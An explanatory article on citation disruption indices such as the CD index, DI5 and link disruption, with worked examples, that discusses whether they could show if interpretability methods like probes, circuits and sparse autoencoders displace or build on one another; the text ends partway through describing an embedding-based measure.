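# Disruption and consolidation indices and what they could show about interpretability research

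## What is a disruption index, and why apply one to interpretability?

A disruption index measures whether later publications cite a paper on its own or together with the older works in its reference list. The score rises when they cite only the paper and falls when they cite both. The best-known version, the CD index (for consolidation and disruption), runs from -1 to 1. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in 2017, and other researchers have since computed it for tens of millions of scientific papers, largely to argue over whether science has become less disruptive. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is a far smaller and younger literature, where the index could help answer the narrower question of whether the field's methods accumulate or replace one another.

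### A citation network in miniature

A citation network is a map of which papers cite which. Each paper is a point, and each entry in a reference list is an arrow from the newer paper to the older one.

In a made-up example, a 2018 paper, P, describes a quick way of sorting galaxies by shape. It cites only two papers: A, from 2009, which introduced an earlier sorting method, and B, from 2014, which improved on A. P is the focal paper, the one being scored, and A and B are its predecessors. Over the next five years, six new papers cite at least one of the three.

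| Later paper | Cites P? | Cites A or B? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | F (focal paper only) |
| 2 | yes | no | F |
| 3 | yes | no | F |
| 4 | yes | yes | B (both) |
| 5 | no | yes | R (predecessor only) |
| 6 | no | yes | R |

The score is a ratio of these three counts. P has more type F papers than type B papers, so its score is positive. The two type R papers bring it closer to zero because they continue with the older methods without building on P. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) describes a scale that runs from papers with only type B papers around them, at the bottom, to papers with only type F papers around them, at the top.

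In these terms, P is mildly disruptive. Later papers mostly cite a disruptive paper without its predecessors and a consolidating paper together with its predecessors. P is called disruptive on the reasoning that its readers no longer need A and B. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) says bluntly that if many papers cite P without citing the works P cites, P has made those works obsolete.

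That is a generous inference. An astronomer who leaves A out may have found a better tool in P, but may also never have read A, or may think A too familiar to need a reference. The citation record alone doesn't show the reason. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about citation graphs in general, and presents a collection of links between AI papers, each labelled with the relation, such as extending a method or disputing a claim.

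In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) interpret the index more modestly, as a measure of relative innovation. By this they mean a paper's ability to displace its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles by meeting the same need. If A is the more cited of P's two references, the score mostly reflects whether astronomers who would once have cited A now cite P. This reading suits interpretability quite well, because the interesting comparison there is also between a method and the specific method that preceded it.

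Calling a paper disruptive or consolidating does not grade its quality. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, had a language model rate papers for disruption and cautioned it that a paper can be excellent and consolidating, that a novel paper may still extend an existing line of work, and that a lightly cited paper may be disruptive. Originality can even go with a lower disruption score. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) reports that among 41 million papers published between 1965 and 2020, those that combined more distant areas of knowledge tended to be less disruptive.

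### Interpretability and three of its methods

A neural network consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the strengths of the connections between units, so nobody chooses what the network ends up computing. When a sentence goes in, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, most of which mean nothing to a human reader.

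*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies models' internal mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by its starting point. Some researchers break a network into parts, then try to work out what each part does. Others start with a human concept and look for the part that matches it. Sparse autoencoders belong to the first approach and probes to the second, while circuit research can use both.

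A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about nouns and verbs, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the activations at that layer for each word, labels the words, and trains the probe on part of this data. If the probe then does well on words that were not in its training data, the layer contains the information in some form. Barez and colleagues place the height of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers probed for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A persistent problem with probing is that the model may hold a piece of information and never use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this among the field's open problems because probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes.

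A circuit is a group of connected components inside a network that carry out an identifiable computation. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the research programme in 2020, working on image models, and others soon extended it to language models. One well-known example involves induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Another circuit completes "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off or overwriting its components and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Sometimes they find a mechanism that no one would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that had learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into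 waves. The researchers who studied it understood the strategy only in retrospect.

Circuit researchers kept finding that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret neuron by neuron. Sparse autoencoders are a response to this problem. The usual explanation for it is superposition, which *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes as a layer representing more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long list, and to rebuild the original activations from those entries. It is called sparse because nearly every entry is zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one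 intelligible concept, which they can name by looking at the texts that activate it. By mid-2024 they had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists many later variants, along with relatives such as transcoders, which imitate the computation a layer performs, and crosscoders, which cover several layers together.

### Building on the last method, or pushing it aside

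In brief, the history of interpretability research runs from probes in the late 2010s to circuits from 2020 and sparse autoencoders a few years later. Someone who knew only these dates might think each approach had replaced the one before.

The detail makes that less likely, or at least less simple. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, some of it from the study of vision in the 1990s. They also see a similarity between today's circuit discovery and attempts in the same decade to extract simple rule-following machines from recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time). Sharkey and colleagues describe the learning method behind sparse autoencoders as a search for the same sort of object that a probe finds, a direction in the activations that carries information, but without human-supplied labels. Researchers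 also now build circuits from features that transcoders have learned. The methods are therefore connected, and a disruption index could settle the separate question of whether people who use the newer ones still cite the older ones.

Interpretability research is growing so fast that an old method can gain users while losing its share of attention. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts about 34 preprints matching mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing in 2020, and 657 in 2025. The post's author also concludes, from a hand-built table of events across AI safety, that research directions rarely die and more often get absorbed into something else. The table is one person's work, and the author is open about its gaps. If the conclusion holds for interpretability methods, citation counts could make an absorbed method look much like a displaced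 one, because people may stop citing the papers that introduced a method once it becomes standard.

Neither answer is inherently better. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call both disruptive and consolidating work essential and suggest that a healthy system likely needs a balance of the two.

Displacement is welcome when the newer method is better, as in language research when the Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced recurrent models. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) reports that the share of recurrent models in its sample of language papers peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the Transformer's share rose from zero to 47%. Few replacements in science are that clear, yet the landmark papers of the period have disruption scores close to zero. The paper by Bahdanau and colleagues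 that brought attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, into machine translation scores 0.10, and BERT, an early and very widely used Transformer model, scores -0.06. A disruption index may therefore also miss a change of method in interpretability.

A paper can also displace earlier work simply because that work is forgotten. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a criticism that mechanistic interpretability engages too little with neighbouring research, and so redefines established concepts, rediscovers existing techniques and overlooks well-known baselines. Such neglect would tend to raise a paper's score. If P does not cite a true ancestor, that ancestor is not among P's predecessors, so a later paper that cites both P and the ancestor still counts as type F.

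Consolidation can also be good or bad. At its best, later authors take up a shared method, find its faults and repair them, citing the earlier work. Something like this is common in AI, if the labels in the collection built by Muntakim and colleagues are a fair guide. A third of the links join a paper to another that addresses a limitation its authors had admitted, and only 1.5% mark a dispute. These proportions depend on how the links were made, since the procedure extends many of them from an extracted sentence to papers with similar content. At its worst, a whole literature keeps refining a method that does not work very well. *SplInterp* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to think sparse autoencoders useful but not a game-changer, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. A long run of papers, each improving the last one's autoencoder and citing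 both that paper and the work it built on, would score as consolidating whether or not the team was right.

### No published scores

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published disruption scores for interpretability papers, either for the field as a whole or separately for probing, circuits or sparse autoencoders.

Several studies come close to applying a disruption index to interpretability research. Huang computed the CD index on 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and sorted the papers by topic. One of the ten largest topics, "Explainable AI Techniques", has 572 papers, but Huang gives no disruption score for it. The topic is also only a loose match for the three methods, and Huang counts only citations between ICLR submissions. *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a student project by Lau and Lau at the University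 of Hong Kong, covers 16,202 papers from four AI conferences but does not separate out interpretability. The inventory by Wu and colleagues lists 105 studies of disruption, on subjects from colorectal surgery to Japanese woodblock prints. None is on interpretability, though the inventory includes only studies with evidence on change over time.

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) is probably the closest thing to a citation study of interpretability research. It starts from papers at two language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023 and follows their citations and references to a network of 185,384 papers. It measures how much interpretability work influences the rest of language research. Measuring whether that work displaces earlier work would require a different count on the same kind of data.

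The gap may have practical causes. *Mechanist* (2026), whose makers built a database of roughly 13,000 mechanistic interpretability studies, notes that the work is scattered across preprints, conference papers and research blogs, and that conventional academic databases do not index some of the blogs. Another possible cause is that the common form of the index counts five years of later citations, so a sparse autoencoder paper from 2023 will not have a complete score until 2028.

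For now, claims about disruption in probing, circuits and sparse autoencoders therefore rest on weaker evidence. Published scores for AI research in general apply only to the extent that interpretability researchers cite the way other AI researchers do. The hand sort, which means reading the reference lists of a few later papers and classing each paper as type F or type B, can illustrate how the count would go for a particular paper, but a few chosen papers cannot provide an estimate of its score. The rest is expectation, based on how the index works and how these researchers are known to cite, and a proper calculation could prove it wrong.

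## How is the CD index calculated?

The CD index is the average score of the later papers that cite the focal paper, its predecessors or both. A later paper scores 1 if it cites only the focal paper, -1 if it cites both the focal paper and a predecessor, and 0 if it cites only predecessors.

### The original definition and the common formula

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, developed the index on 2.9 million US patents. Patents have fairly dependable reference lists, because inventors must cite the relevant earlier technology and examiners check what they cite. For each later patent, two facts matter. The number f is 1 if the later patent cites the focal patent and 0 if it does not. The number b is 1 if the later patent cites at least one predecessor and 0 if it cites none. The later patent then contributes

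(f - 2fb) / w

to the total, where w is a weight. The CD index is the total divided by n, the number of later patents that cite the focal patent, a predecessor or both.

With w set to 1, a type F patent (f = 1, b = 0) contributes 1. A type B patent (f = 1, b = 1) contributes 1 - 2 = -1. A type R patent (f = 0) contributes 0 but still counts towards n. The 2 in the formula makes a type B patent subtract as much as a type F patent adds, which keeps the score between -1 and 1. Funk and Owen-Smith suggest that the weights could make older citations count for more or less, or separate the citations that examiners add from those that applicants choose, but they left every weight at 1 in their own analyses. Their example has three type F patents, two of type B and one of type R, so the contributions sum to 1 and the score is 1/6, or 0.17.

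Since the contributions always sum to F - B, and n is F + B + R, the definition with equal weights reduces to the form that most later researchers use:

CD = (F - B) / (F + B + R)

The galaxy-sorting paper P has three type F papers, one type B and two type R, so its CD index is (3 - 1) / 6 = 0.33.

F raises the score and B lowers it. R is meant to weaken a disruptive score, as Leibel and Bornmann (2023) explain in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, and the two type R papers do this for P. This works only when F is larger than B. When B is larger, the score is negative, and each additional type R paper moves it up towards zero, so the focal paper looks less consolidating. Leibel and Bornmann call this an inconsistency, and it is hard to defend, because later papers that ignore the focal paper and cite its predecessors are hardly evidence that it consolidated those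 predecessors less.

Type B papers also count equally, whether they share one reference with the focal paper or thirty. Some variants, such as DI5, require more than one shared reference.

A patent can score zero in more than one way. If later patents cite its predecessors but never the focal patent itself, F and B are both zero and so is the score. One of Funk and Owen-Smith's examples, a 1990 patent on extracting gas from shale, received no citations in its first five years and scores 0.00. A Kodak patent on organic light-emitting cells also scores 0.00, but it received two citations in the same period, almost certainly one of type F and one of type B. The index is undefined if no later patent cites the focal patent or its predecessors, which happened with 2.8% of the patents after five years.

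### Adding the size of the audience

The CD index describes the direction of a paper's effect and takes no account of how many people it affected. Funk and Owen-Smith therefore proposed a second index, mCD, which multiplies the score by the number of citations the focal patent itself received:

mCD = (F + B) × CD

The most extreme consolidating case is a 2005 Monsanto patent for a soybean variety that tolerates the company's own herbicide. Within five years, 150 later patents had cited it, and all of them also cited at least one of its predecessors. Its CD score is -0.85 rather than -1 because some other patents cited only the predecessors. The published figures imply 26 of these, since -150/176 is about -0.85. Multiplying the unrounded score by 150 gives an mCD of -127.84, the lowest in the set; the highest is 222.67.

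Few researchers have taken up mCD. Leibel and Bornmann report the objection that citation counts dominate the result because their scale is much larger than that of disruption scores. The original article is the better source for the formula, because the version in Leibel and Bornmann's review divides by n a second time, which would give the soybean patent an mCD of about -0.73.

### One generic reference

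Imagine a paper that 100 later papers have cited. Forty cite it without any of its predecessors and 60 cite it with at least one. Another 300 papers cite a predecessor but not the paper itself. Its score is

(40 - 60) / (40 + 60 + 300) = -20 / 400 = -0.05

which makes it mildly consolidating.

Now suppose the paper's authors had also cited the statistics package they used to analyse their data. This is a generic reference, since it says almost nothing about where the paper's ideas came from. Thirty of the 40 type F papers happen to cite the same package, so they become type B. A further 100,000 papers cite the package and not the focal paper, and to keep the sum simple, the original 300 type R papers are among them. The score becomes

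(10 - 90) / (10 + 90 + 100,000) = -80 / 100,100 = about -0.0008

although neither the research nor its readership has changed. The two effects of the extra reference pull in opposite directions, as the middle rows of this table show.

| Change to the invented network | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 300 | -0.05 |
| Only the 30 citing papers change type | 10 | 90 | 300 | -0.2 |
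| Only the type R papers increase | 40 | 60 | 100,000 | -0.0002 |
| Both | 10 | 90 | 100,000 | -0.0008 |

The change of type alone would make the paper look four times as consolidating. But the extra type R papers shrink the score by far more than that, so the paper ends up looking almost neutral. A generic reference can also reverse the score's sign. If the paper had started with F = 60 and B = 40, its score would have been 0.05, and moving 30 papers from F to B would have left it slightly below zero.

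Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) point out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that the more works a paper cites, the more likely it is that at least one of them is very highly cited, and a single such work is enough to make R much larger. They analysed 3 million papers published between 1990 and 2009, holding publication year, number of authors and number of citations constant. Having 50 references rather than 5 was associated with a score about 0.06 lower, which is more than the difference between the invented paper's score and zero.

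### Missing references and very few citations

If a paper has no references, no later paper can be of type B or type R, so its score is F / F = 1 as soon as one paper cites it. The patents for the scanning tunnelling microscope and for the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard way of copying DNA, list no earlier US patents. Both score 1.00 in Funk and Owen-Smith's table, the microscope with five citations and PCR with 42. Both were major inventions, but a trivial patent that cited no earlier patents and received one citation would have scored the same.

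Hardly any research articles cite nothing. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, attribute most zero-reference records to faulty data and confirm that the index gives them its maximum value by definition. Lin and colleagues write that such records may score zero. The formula doesn't produce that result, but a programmer could choose to assign it, so readers may want to check how a given dataset scores these records.

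Missing references are harder to notice when the database lacks only some of them. In the invented network, suppose the database omits the paper's reference to one important predecessor, and that 30 of the type B papers and 200 of the type R papers cite that predecessor and no other. The 30 now count as type F, and the 200 drop out of the calculation. The score rises from -0.05 to (70 - 30) / (70 + 30 + 100) = 0.2, so a consolidating paper now looks fairly disruptive.

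Reference lists in citation databases are usually incomplete. Leibel and Bornmann looked for papers from 2000 to 2005 whose every reference had its own record in the Web of Science, a large commercial database, and found 187,103 out of 8,631,202, or about 2%. Many of the missing references will be books, reports and other works that the database was never meant to include, but a calculation that relies on linked records still leaves them out. They kept only the papers with complete lists, and of those only papers with at least ten references, because very short lists also inflate scores. As a result, four in five papers in their sample come from biology or medicine.

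Other researchers filter less. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) requires each paper to have at least one reference and one citation. That removes the automatic scores of 1 but would keep a paper with only two of its forty references in the database.

Low citation counts cause a different problem. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give the example of a paper with three citations, two of type F and one of type B, and no type R papers. Its score is (2 - 1) / 3 = 0.33. They use it to show that a paper can have a positive score without any real influence. By comparison, 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers average only 0.1, according to Lin and colleagues. A paper with 2,000 type F and 1,000 type B papers would also score 0.33, but one more citation would barely change its score. For the paper with three citations,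 one more type B paper would lower the score to 0, and a second would lower it to -0.2.

### Local displacement and the burden of a famous reference

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by F + B, the number of papers that cite the focal paper, separates two things that the score mixes together:

CD = [(F - B) / (F + B)] / [1 + R / (F + B)]

The numerator is local displacement, which ranges from -1 to 1 and depends only on papers that cite the focal paper. The denominator is 1 plus the number of type R papers per citation to the focal paper. In the invented network, before the generic reference is added, local displacement is -20/100 = -0.2 and there are 300/100 = 3 type R papers per citation, so the score is -0.2 / (1 + 3) = -0.05, as before.

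Very different papers can have the same score. If a paper has F = 0, B = 100 and R = 1,900, every paper that cites it also cites a predecessor, so its local displacement is -1, the lowest possible. But it has 19 type R papers per citation, so its score is -1 / (1 + 19), which is again -0.05.

Petersen and colleagues published this rearrangement in 2023. Lin and colleagues arrived at the same one in 2025 and went on to argue that the denominator mostly reflects the focal paper's most-cited reference.

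First, they replace R with the total number of citations to all the references. They justify this by saying that the number of papers citing both the focal paper and a reference is usually about a tenth of that total. The replacement is also rough because a paper that cites four of the references adds one to R but four to the total.

Next, Lin and colleagues estimate what share of that total the most-cited reference receives. In 1,000 randomly chosen papers, citations to the references fell off roughly with the square of a reference's rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. From the fitted curve, they calculate that the top reference should receive about 42% of all the citations. The average they observed in the same papers was 40%, a large share for one work in a list that averages 29.

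Finally, if the top reference holds 40% of the citations, the total is 2.5 times the top reference's own count. Lin and colleagues define the knowledge burden as the citations of the most-cited reference divided by the citations of the focal paper, which gives

CD ≈ local displacement / (1 + 2.5 × burden)

In the version they go on to use, the 2.5 has disappeared without explanation:

CD ≈ local displacement / (1 + burden)

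The two formulas can give noticeably different scores. If the 3 in the invented network is 2.5 times the burden, the burden must be 1.2. The first formula then gives the correct score of -0.05, while the shorter one gives -0.2 / 2.2, or about -0.09. The shorter formula is good enough for seeing whether the burden raises or lowers a score, but counting R is safer for calculating the actual value.

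The burden explains why most scores are close to zero. Among 22 million journal articles with at least ten citations, the median local displacement is -0.2, so the typical paper is moderately consolidating among the papers that cite it. The median burden is 119, meaning the typical paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper does. Only about 1% of papers have more citations than their most-cited reference.

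Lin and colleagues multiply the two medians and get a typical score of about -0.002. The median they observe is about -0.0001, twenty times closer to zero. Restoring the missing 2.5 brings the estimate to about -0.0007, which closes part of the gap. An exact match was unlikely because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products, and because their distribution of full scores covers a wider set of papers, including those with a single citation.

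Scores are packed so tightly that a score near zero can still rank near the top or bottom. The paper that reported the human genome sequence scores -0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6%. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* therefore converts each score into a percentile among papers from the same year.

The two groups agree on the algebra but disagree about whether it reveals a fault in the index. Petersen and colleagues think the index has a basic defect, because local displacement stays between -1 and 1 while the number of type R papers per citation has no upper limit. Scores are therefore bound to drift towards zero as the literature grows, whatever scientists are doing. Lin and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the rare exceptions stand out. By their shorter formula, a paper with a local displacement of 0.5 scores 0.25 if it has as many citations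 as its top reference, and 0.45 if it has ten times as many, which happens in about 0.03% of cases. They recommend local displacement over the full index for distinguishing between more ordinary papers.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the length of the reference list does not matter in itself, because the score does not depend on the number of references among papers with nearly the same local displacement and the same burden. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since local displacement and burden almost determine the score and leave little for length to explain once both are fixed. A long list can still lower a score by changing those two quantities, as the statistics package did.

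### The same paper at different times

F, B and R all grow as new papers appear, so a score depends on the date when it is calculated. Funk and Owen-Smith mostly counted citations from the first five years, because annual citations of most patents peak within that time. Some patents' scores still changed considerably afterwards. The patent for PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, had 33 citations and a score of 0.16 after five years. By 2010, nine years after it was granted, it had 193 citations and a score of 0.37. In the early years, most later patents in its network cited its predecessors but not PageRank itself. Patents that cited PageRank without citing its predecessors became common only after 2007.

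Lin and colleagues advise against five-year windows for papers because they think a score may need ten years or more to settle, particularly for disruptive papers, which tend to win recognition slowly. Leibel and Bornmann add that the same paper can look disruptive in one window and consolidating in another, and that nobody knows which window best captures its true character. Researchers also have to choose when the window starts. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* starts it in the year after publication, so citations from the publication year do not count.

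Published scores for the same paper can differ widely. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 in Web of Science data with a five-year window, while Lin and colleagues report 0.96 using OpenAlex, a free database with different coverage. Because the database and the treatment of time both differ, we can't tell from these two scores how much each contributed to the gap.

In the split formula, type R papers can only pull a score towards zero, so local displacement must be at least as far from zero as the score. A score of 0.62 therefore means that at least 81% of the papers citing Watson and Crick cited none of their references, and that there were at most about 61 type R papers for every 100 papers citing Watson and Crick. For a score of 0.96, the figures are at least 98% and at most about 4. On either calculation, the double helix had drawn attention away from earlier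 proposals, such as Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's three-stranded structure.

Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure also collected more than 100 citations within five years, and both papers are associated with Nobel Prizes. But Kohn and Sham built their method on established theorems, and their paper's five-year score is -0.22. By the same reasoning, at least 61% of the papers that cited it also cited one of its references.

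## What do the alternative indices change?

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the CD index, most of them meant to fix one fault. Many still count type F, B and R papers but change which papers each count includes. Others score each reference separately, or use a map of the whole citation network or the text of the papers instead of counts. The invented network of 40 type F, 60 type B and 300 type R papers, which has a CD index of -0.05, can illustrate the simpler alternatives.

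### Dropping the type R papers

The bluntest way to stop type R papers from shrinking a score is to leave them out:

(F - B) / (F + B)

This is local displacement used as an index on its own, so the invented network scores -0.2. Its sign always matches the CD index's, since both depend only on whether F is larger than B, but the two indices can rank papers very differently. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) uses this version as its main outcome.

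The drawback of dropping R is that the score no longer reflects what the rest of the field is doing. Suppose a paper has a single citation, of type F, in a field where 10,000 other papers go on citing its predecessors. Its CD index is about 0.0001, which seems fair. Without R it scores 1, the same as a paper that 500 later papers cite without citing its predecessors. Anyone who drops R therefore needs to set a minimum number of citations, and any minimum is a bit arbitrary.

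Dropping R doesn't protect against generic references either. When the invented paper also cites a statistics package, 30 of its type F papers become type B, and its score without R falls from -0.2 to (10 - 90) / 100 = -0.8.

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues plot landmark papers in language research on a normalised index that omits type R papers. The values are still small and mixed, so type R papers can't be the cause. The paper that introduced the Transformer is missing from the plot because OpenAlex has no clean record of it, and changing the formula wouldn't fix that.

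### Discounting weak links and famous references

DI5, which Lutz Bornmann and colleagues proposed in 2020, counts a type B paper only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's predecessors. If B5 is the number of papers that pass this test,

DI5 = (F - B5) / (F + B5 + R)

*Synergy, not size* (Zheng and Hou, 2025) uses the smaller count in both the numerator and the denominator, and applies this formula to more than 14 million papers. If 20 of the 60 type B papers in the invented network pass, the score becomes (40 - 20) / (40 + 20 + 300) = 20/360 = 0.056, so the paper changes from mildly consolidating to mildly disruptive.

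The sign flips because the threshold removes the 40 weaker type B papers from the calculation but keeps every type F paper. A paper's DI5 can therefore never be lower than its CD index. If a paper has only four references, no later paper can cite five of them, so its DI5 cannot be negative even if every paper that cites it also cites all four. Zero is thus a poor dividing line between disruptive and consolidating papers. DI5 is safer for ranking papers with similar reference lists than for labelling them, though Leibel and Bornmann conclude that it agrees with expert judgement better than the original index does.

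The threshold also doesn't change R. A type R paper still needs to cite only one predecessor, so one heavily cited reference can still dominate the score. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026) relays the concern that this gives researchers a reason to leave out important sources.

In 2023 Deng and Zeng proposed a percentage threshold, which removes the most highly cited X% of references before anything is counted. X is usually set at 3. A later paper that cites the focal paper but shares only removed references with it moves from type B to type F, and one that cites only removed references drops out of R. If the rule removes only the statistics package, the invented network goes back to what it was.

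| Index | Before citing the statistics package | After |
|---|---|---|
| CD index | -0.05 | -0.0008 |
| Without R | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| DI5 | 0.056 | -0.0001 |
| CD index without the package | -0.05 | -0.05 |

The DI5 row assumes the same 20 papers pass the threshold both times. The 30 papers that became type B share only the package citation with the focal paper, so DI5 excludes them but doesn't return them to F.

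The rule in the last row, which deletes a paper's most-cited references, completely solves the problem when such a reference is a statistics package. But the reference may instead be the method the paper replaced, and citation counts can't distinguish the two cases. If Lin and colleagues are right that the index mostly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, the rule will often delete the comparison that matters.

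Another of Bornmann's variants counts as predecessors all the works cited by any paper in the same journal and year as the focal paper. Authors therefore cannot raise their paper's score simply by leaving out an earlier work that their colleagues cited. However, the longer list of predecessors includes many works on unrelated subjects.

### Counting links instead of papers

The dependency index, DEP, avoids a cut-off by counting every link between the citing papers and the predecessors:

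DEP = links to predecessors / papers citing the focal paper

If the 20 stronger type B papers in the invented network cite six predecessors each and the other 40 cite one each, there are 120 + 40 = 160 links. DEP is then 160/100 = 1.6, so the average citing paper also cites 1.6 predecessors. If all 60 cited only one each, DEP would be 0.6, but the CD index would be the same. High DEP values mean consolidation, so its scale runs opposite to those of the other indices.

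DEP ignores type R papers and has no upper limit. It tends to be higher for papers with long reference lists, because the papers that cite them have more of those references to cite as well. Some researchers reverse the scale by subtracting each value from the highest in their sample and adding 1, but a single paper with an extreme value then shifts every paper's score.

Shibayama and Wang's originality index corrects for the length of the reference list by dividing the number of links between citing papers and references by the number possible, then subtracting the result from 1. The invented network has 160 of a possible 4,000 links (40 references × 100 citing papers), so its originality score is 1 - 160/4,000 = 0.96. But adding ten references that none of the citing papers use would raise the score slightly, to 0.968, without making the work any more original.

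### Disrupting earlier work and being disrupted in turn

Most of these indices treat disruption and consolidation as opposites, so more of one means less of the other. Loet Leydesdorff and colleagues suggested reporting separate scores, F / (F + B + R) for disruption and B / (F + B + R) for consolidation. In their example, one paper has F = 10, B = 10 and R = 100, and another has F = 10, B = 100 and R = 10. The CD index is 0 for the first and -0.75 for the second, but both have a disruption score of 10/120, or 0.083. It is odd to call them equally disruptive, because half of the papers citing the first cite none of its references, compared with only one in eleven for the second.

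A paper can also consolidate one predecessor while disrupting another. Chen and colleagues (2021) give the example of digital photography, which built on electronics but displaced chemical photography. An average over both would hide this difference, so they calculated disruption and consolidation separately for each predecessor of a patent.

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science*, take a similar step and then turn the calculation round, to ask what later papers do to the focal paper. Their basic unit is a single citation link. For a focal paper and one of its references,

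link disruption = (focal only - both) / (focal only + both + reference only)

where each term is a number of later papers. This is the CD index for a paper with just one predecessor. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses the same ratio with a five-year window.

The galaxy-sorting paper P cites a 2009 paper and a 2014 paper. Suppose that, of six later papers, three cite only P, one cites P and the 2009 paper, one cites only the 2009 paper, and one cites only the 2014 paper. P's link to the 2009 paper scores (3 - 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4, and its link to the 2014 paper scores (4 - 0) / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. P has displaced the newer method more than the older one, but the CD index of 0.33 does not show this difference.

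A paper's reference disruption is the average over all its references, here 0.6. A generic reference has a limited effect on this average because it changes only one link out of perhaps 40. Obscure references are more of a problem. If no later paper cites a reference, the link to it scores 1 as soon as the focal paper is cited, so a list padded with forgotten works looks disruptive.

Citation disruption applies the same formula one step later, to the links between a paper and those that cite it. Suppose paper Q cites P, and eight later papers cite Q without P, two cite both, and five cite P without Q. The link from Q to P scores (8 - 2) / 15 = 0.4, so Q is displacing P. If two cited Q without P and eight cited both, the score would be -0.4, and Q would be consolidating P. P's citation disruption is the average score over all the papers that cite it. Deng and colleagues call a paper persistently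 disruptive if it has high reference disruption and low citation disruption.

Measuring reference disruption and citation disruption separately suits a question about cumulative progress much better than a single score does. If a field drops its main method every three years, each new method's founding paper would have high reference disruption because it displaces the previous method, but the next method would soon displace it too. In another field, one new method displaces the old one and everyone then builds on it for twenty years. The CD index could be equally high for the founding papers in both fields, but citation disruption would be low only in the second. A field that never replaces anything would score low on both measures.

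Deng and colleagues found papers that disrupt earlier work and are themselves disrupted later. Persistently disruptive papers were more likely to win awards and attracted many citations. Recent papers and papers by large teams were less disruptive overall, but those that did displace earlier work were more likely to persist.

Wu and colleagues, whose inventory summarises the study's 90 million papers, report that both kinds of disruption decline with publication year, while the share of persistently disruptive papers rises. They attribute the rise to the fall in citation disruption. On this account, newer papers displace less earlier work, but they last longer because fewer later papers displace them.

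Citation disruption takes two rounds of publication to measure, because it depends on papers that cite P's citing papers. If one of P's citing papers has no citations yet, its link to P contributes zero as long as other papers also cite P, so young papers look neither displaced nor consolidated. The measure also requires a lot of data. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, needed 1.8 billion citation links to compare countries this way.

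### Measuring distance across the whole network

In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout, and a few weeks later Peter Higgs, independently proposed the mechanism that gives elementary particles mass. Englert and Brout's paper has a disruption score of 0.15, in the top 2.8%, while Higgs's has a score of -0.27, in the bottom 0.1%. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, by Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, uses this pair to introduce the Embedding Disruptiveness Measure (EDM), which they published in *Science Advances* in 2026.

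Such gaps arise when discoverers cite each other. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the example of two teams that announced the same new particle in the same journal issue in November 1974, each citing the other. Each paper became a predecessor of the other, so every later paper that cited both counted as type B. The citations between them moved both papers from the top few per cent to the bottom 1%.

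EDM starts with random walks. A program picks a paper and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen citation link to another, recording the chain of papers it passes through. Since citations have a direction, the program can distinguish a paper's descendants in the chain, which came later, from its antecedents. The chains also connect papers that never cite each other but are linked through a third paper.

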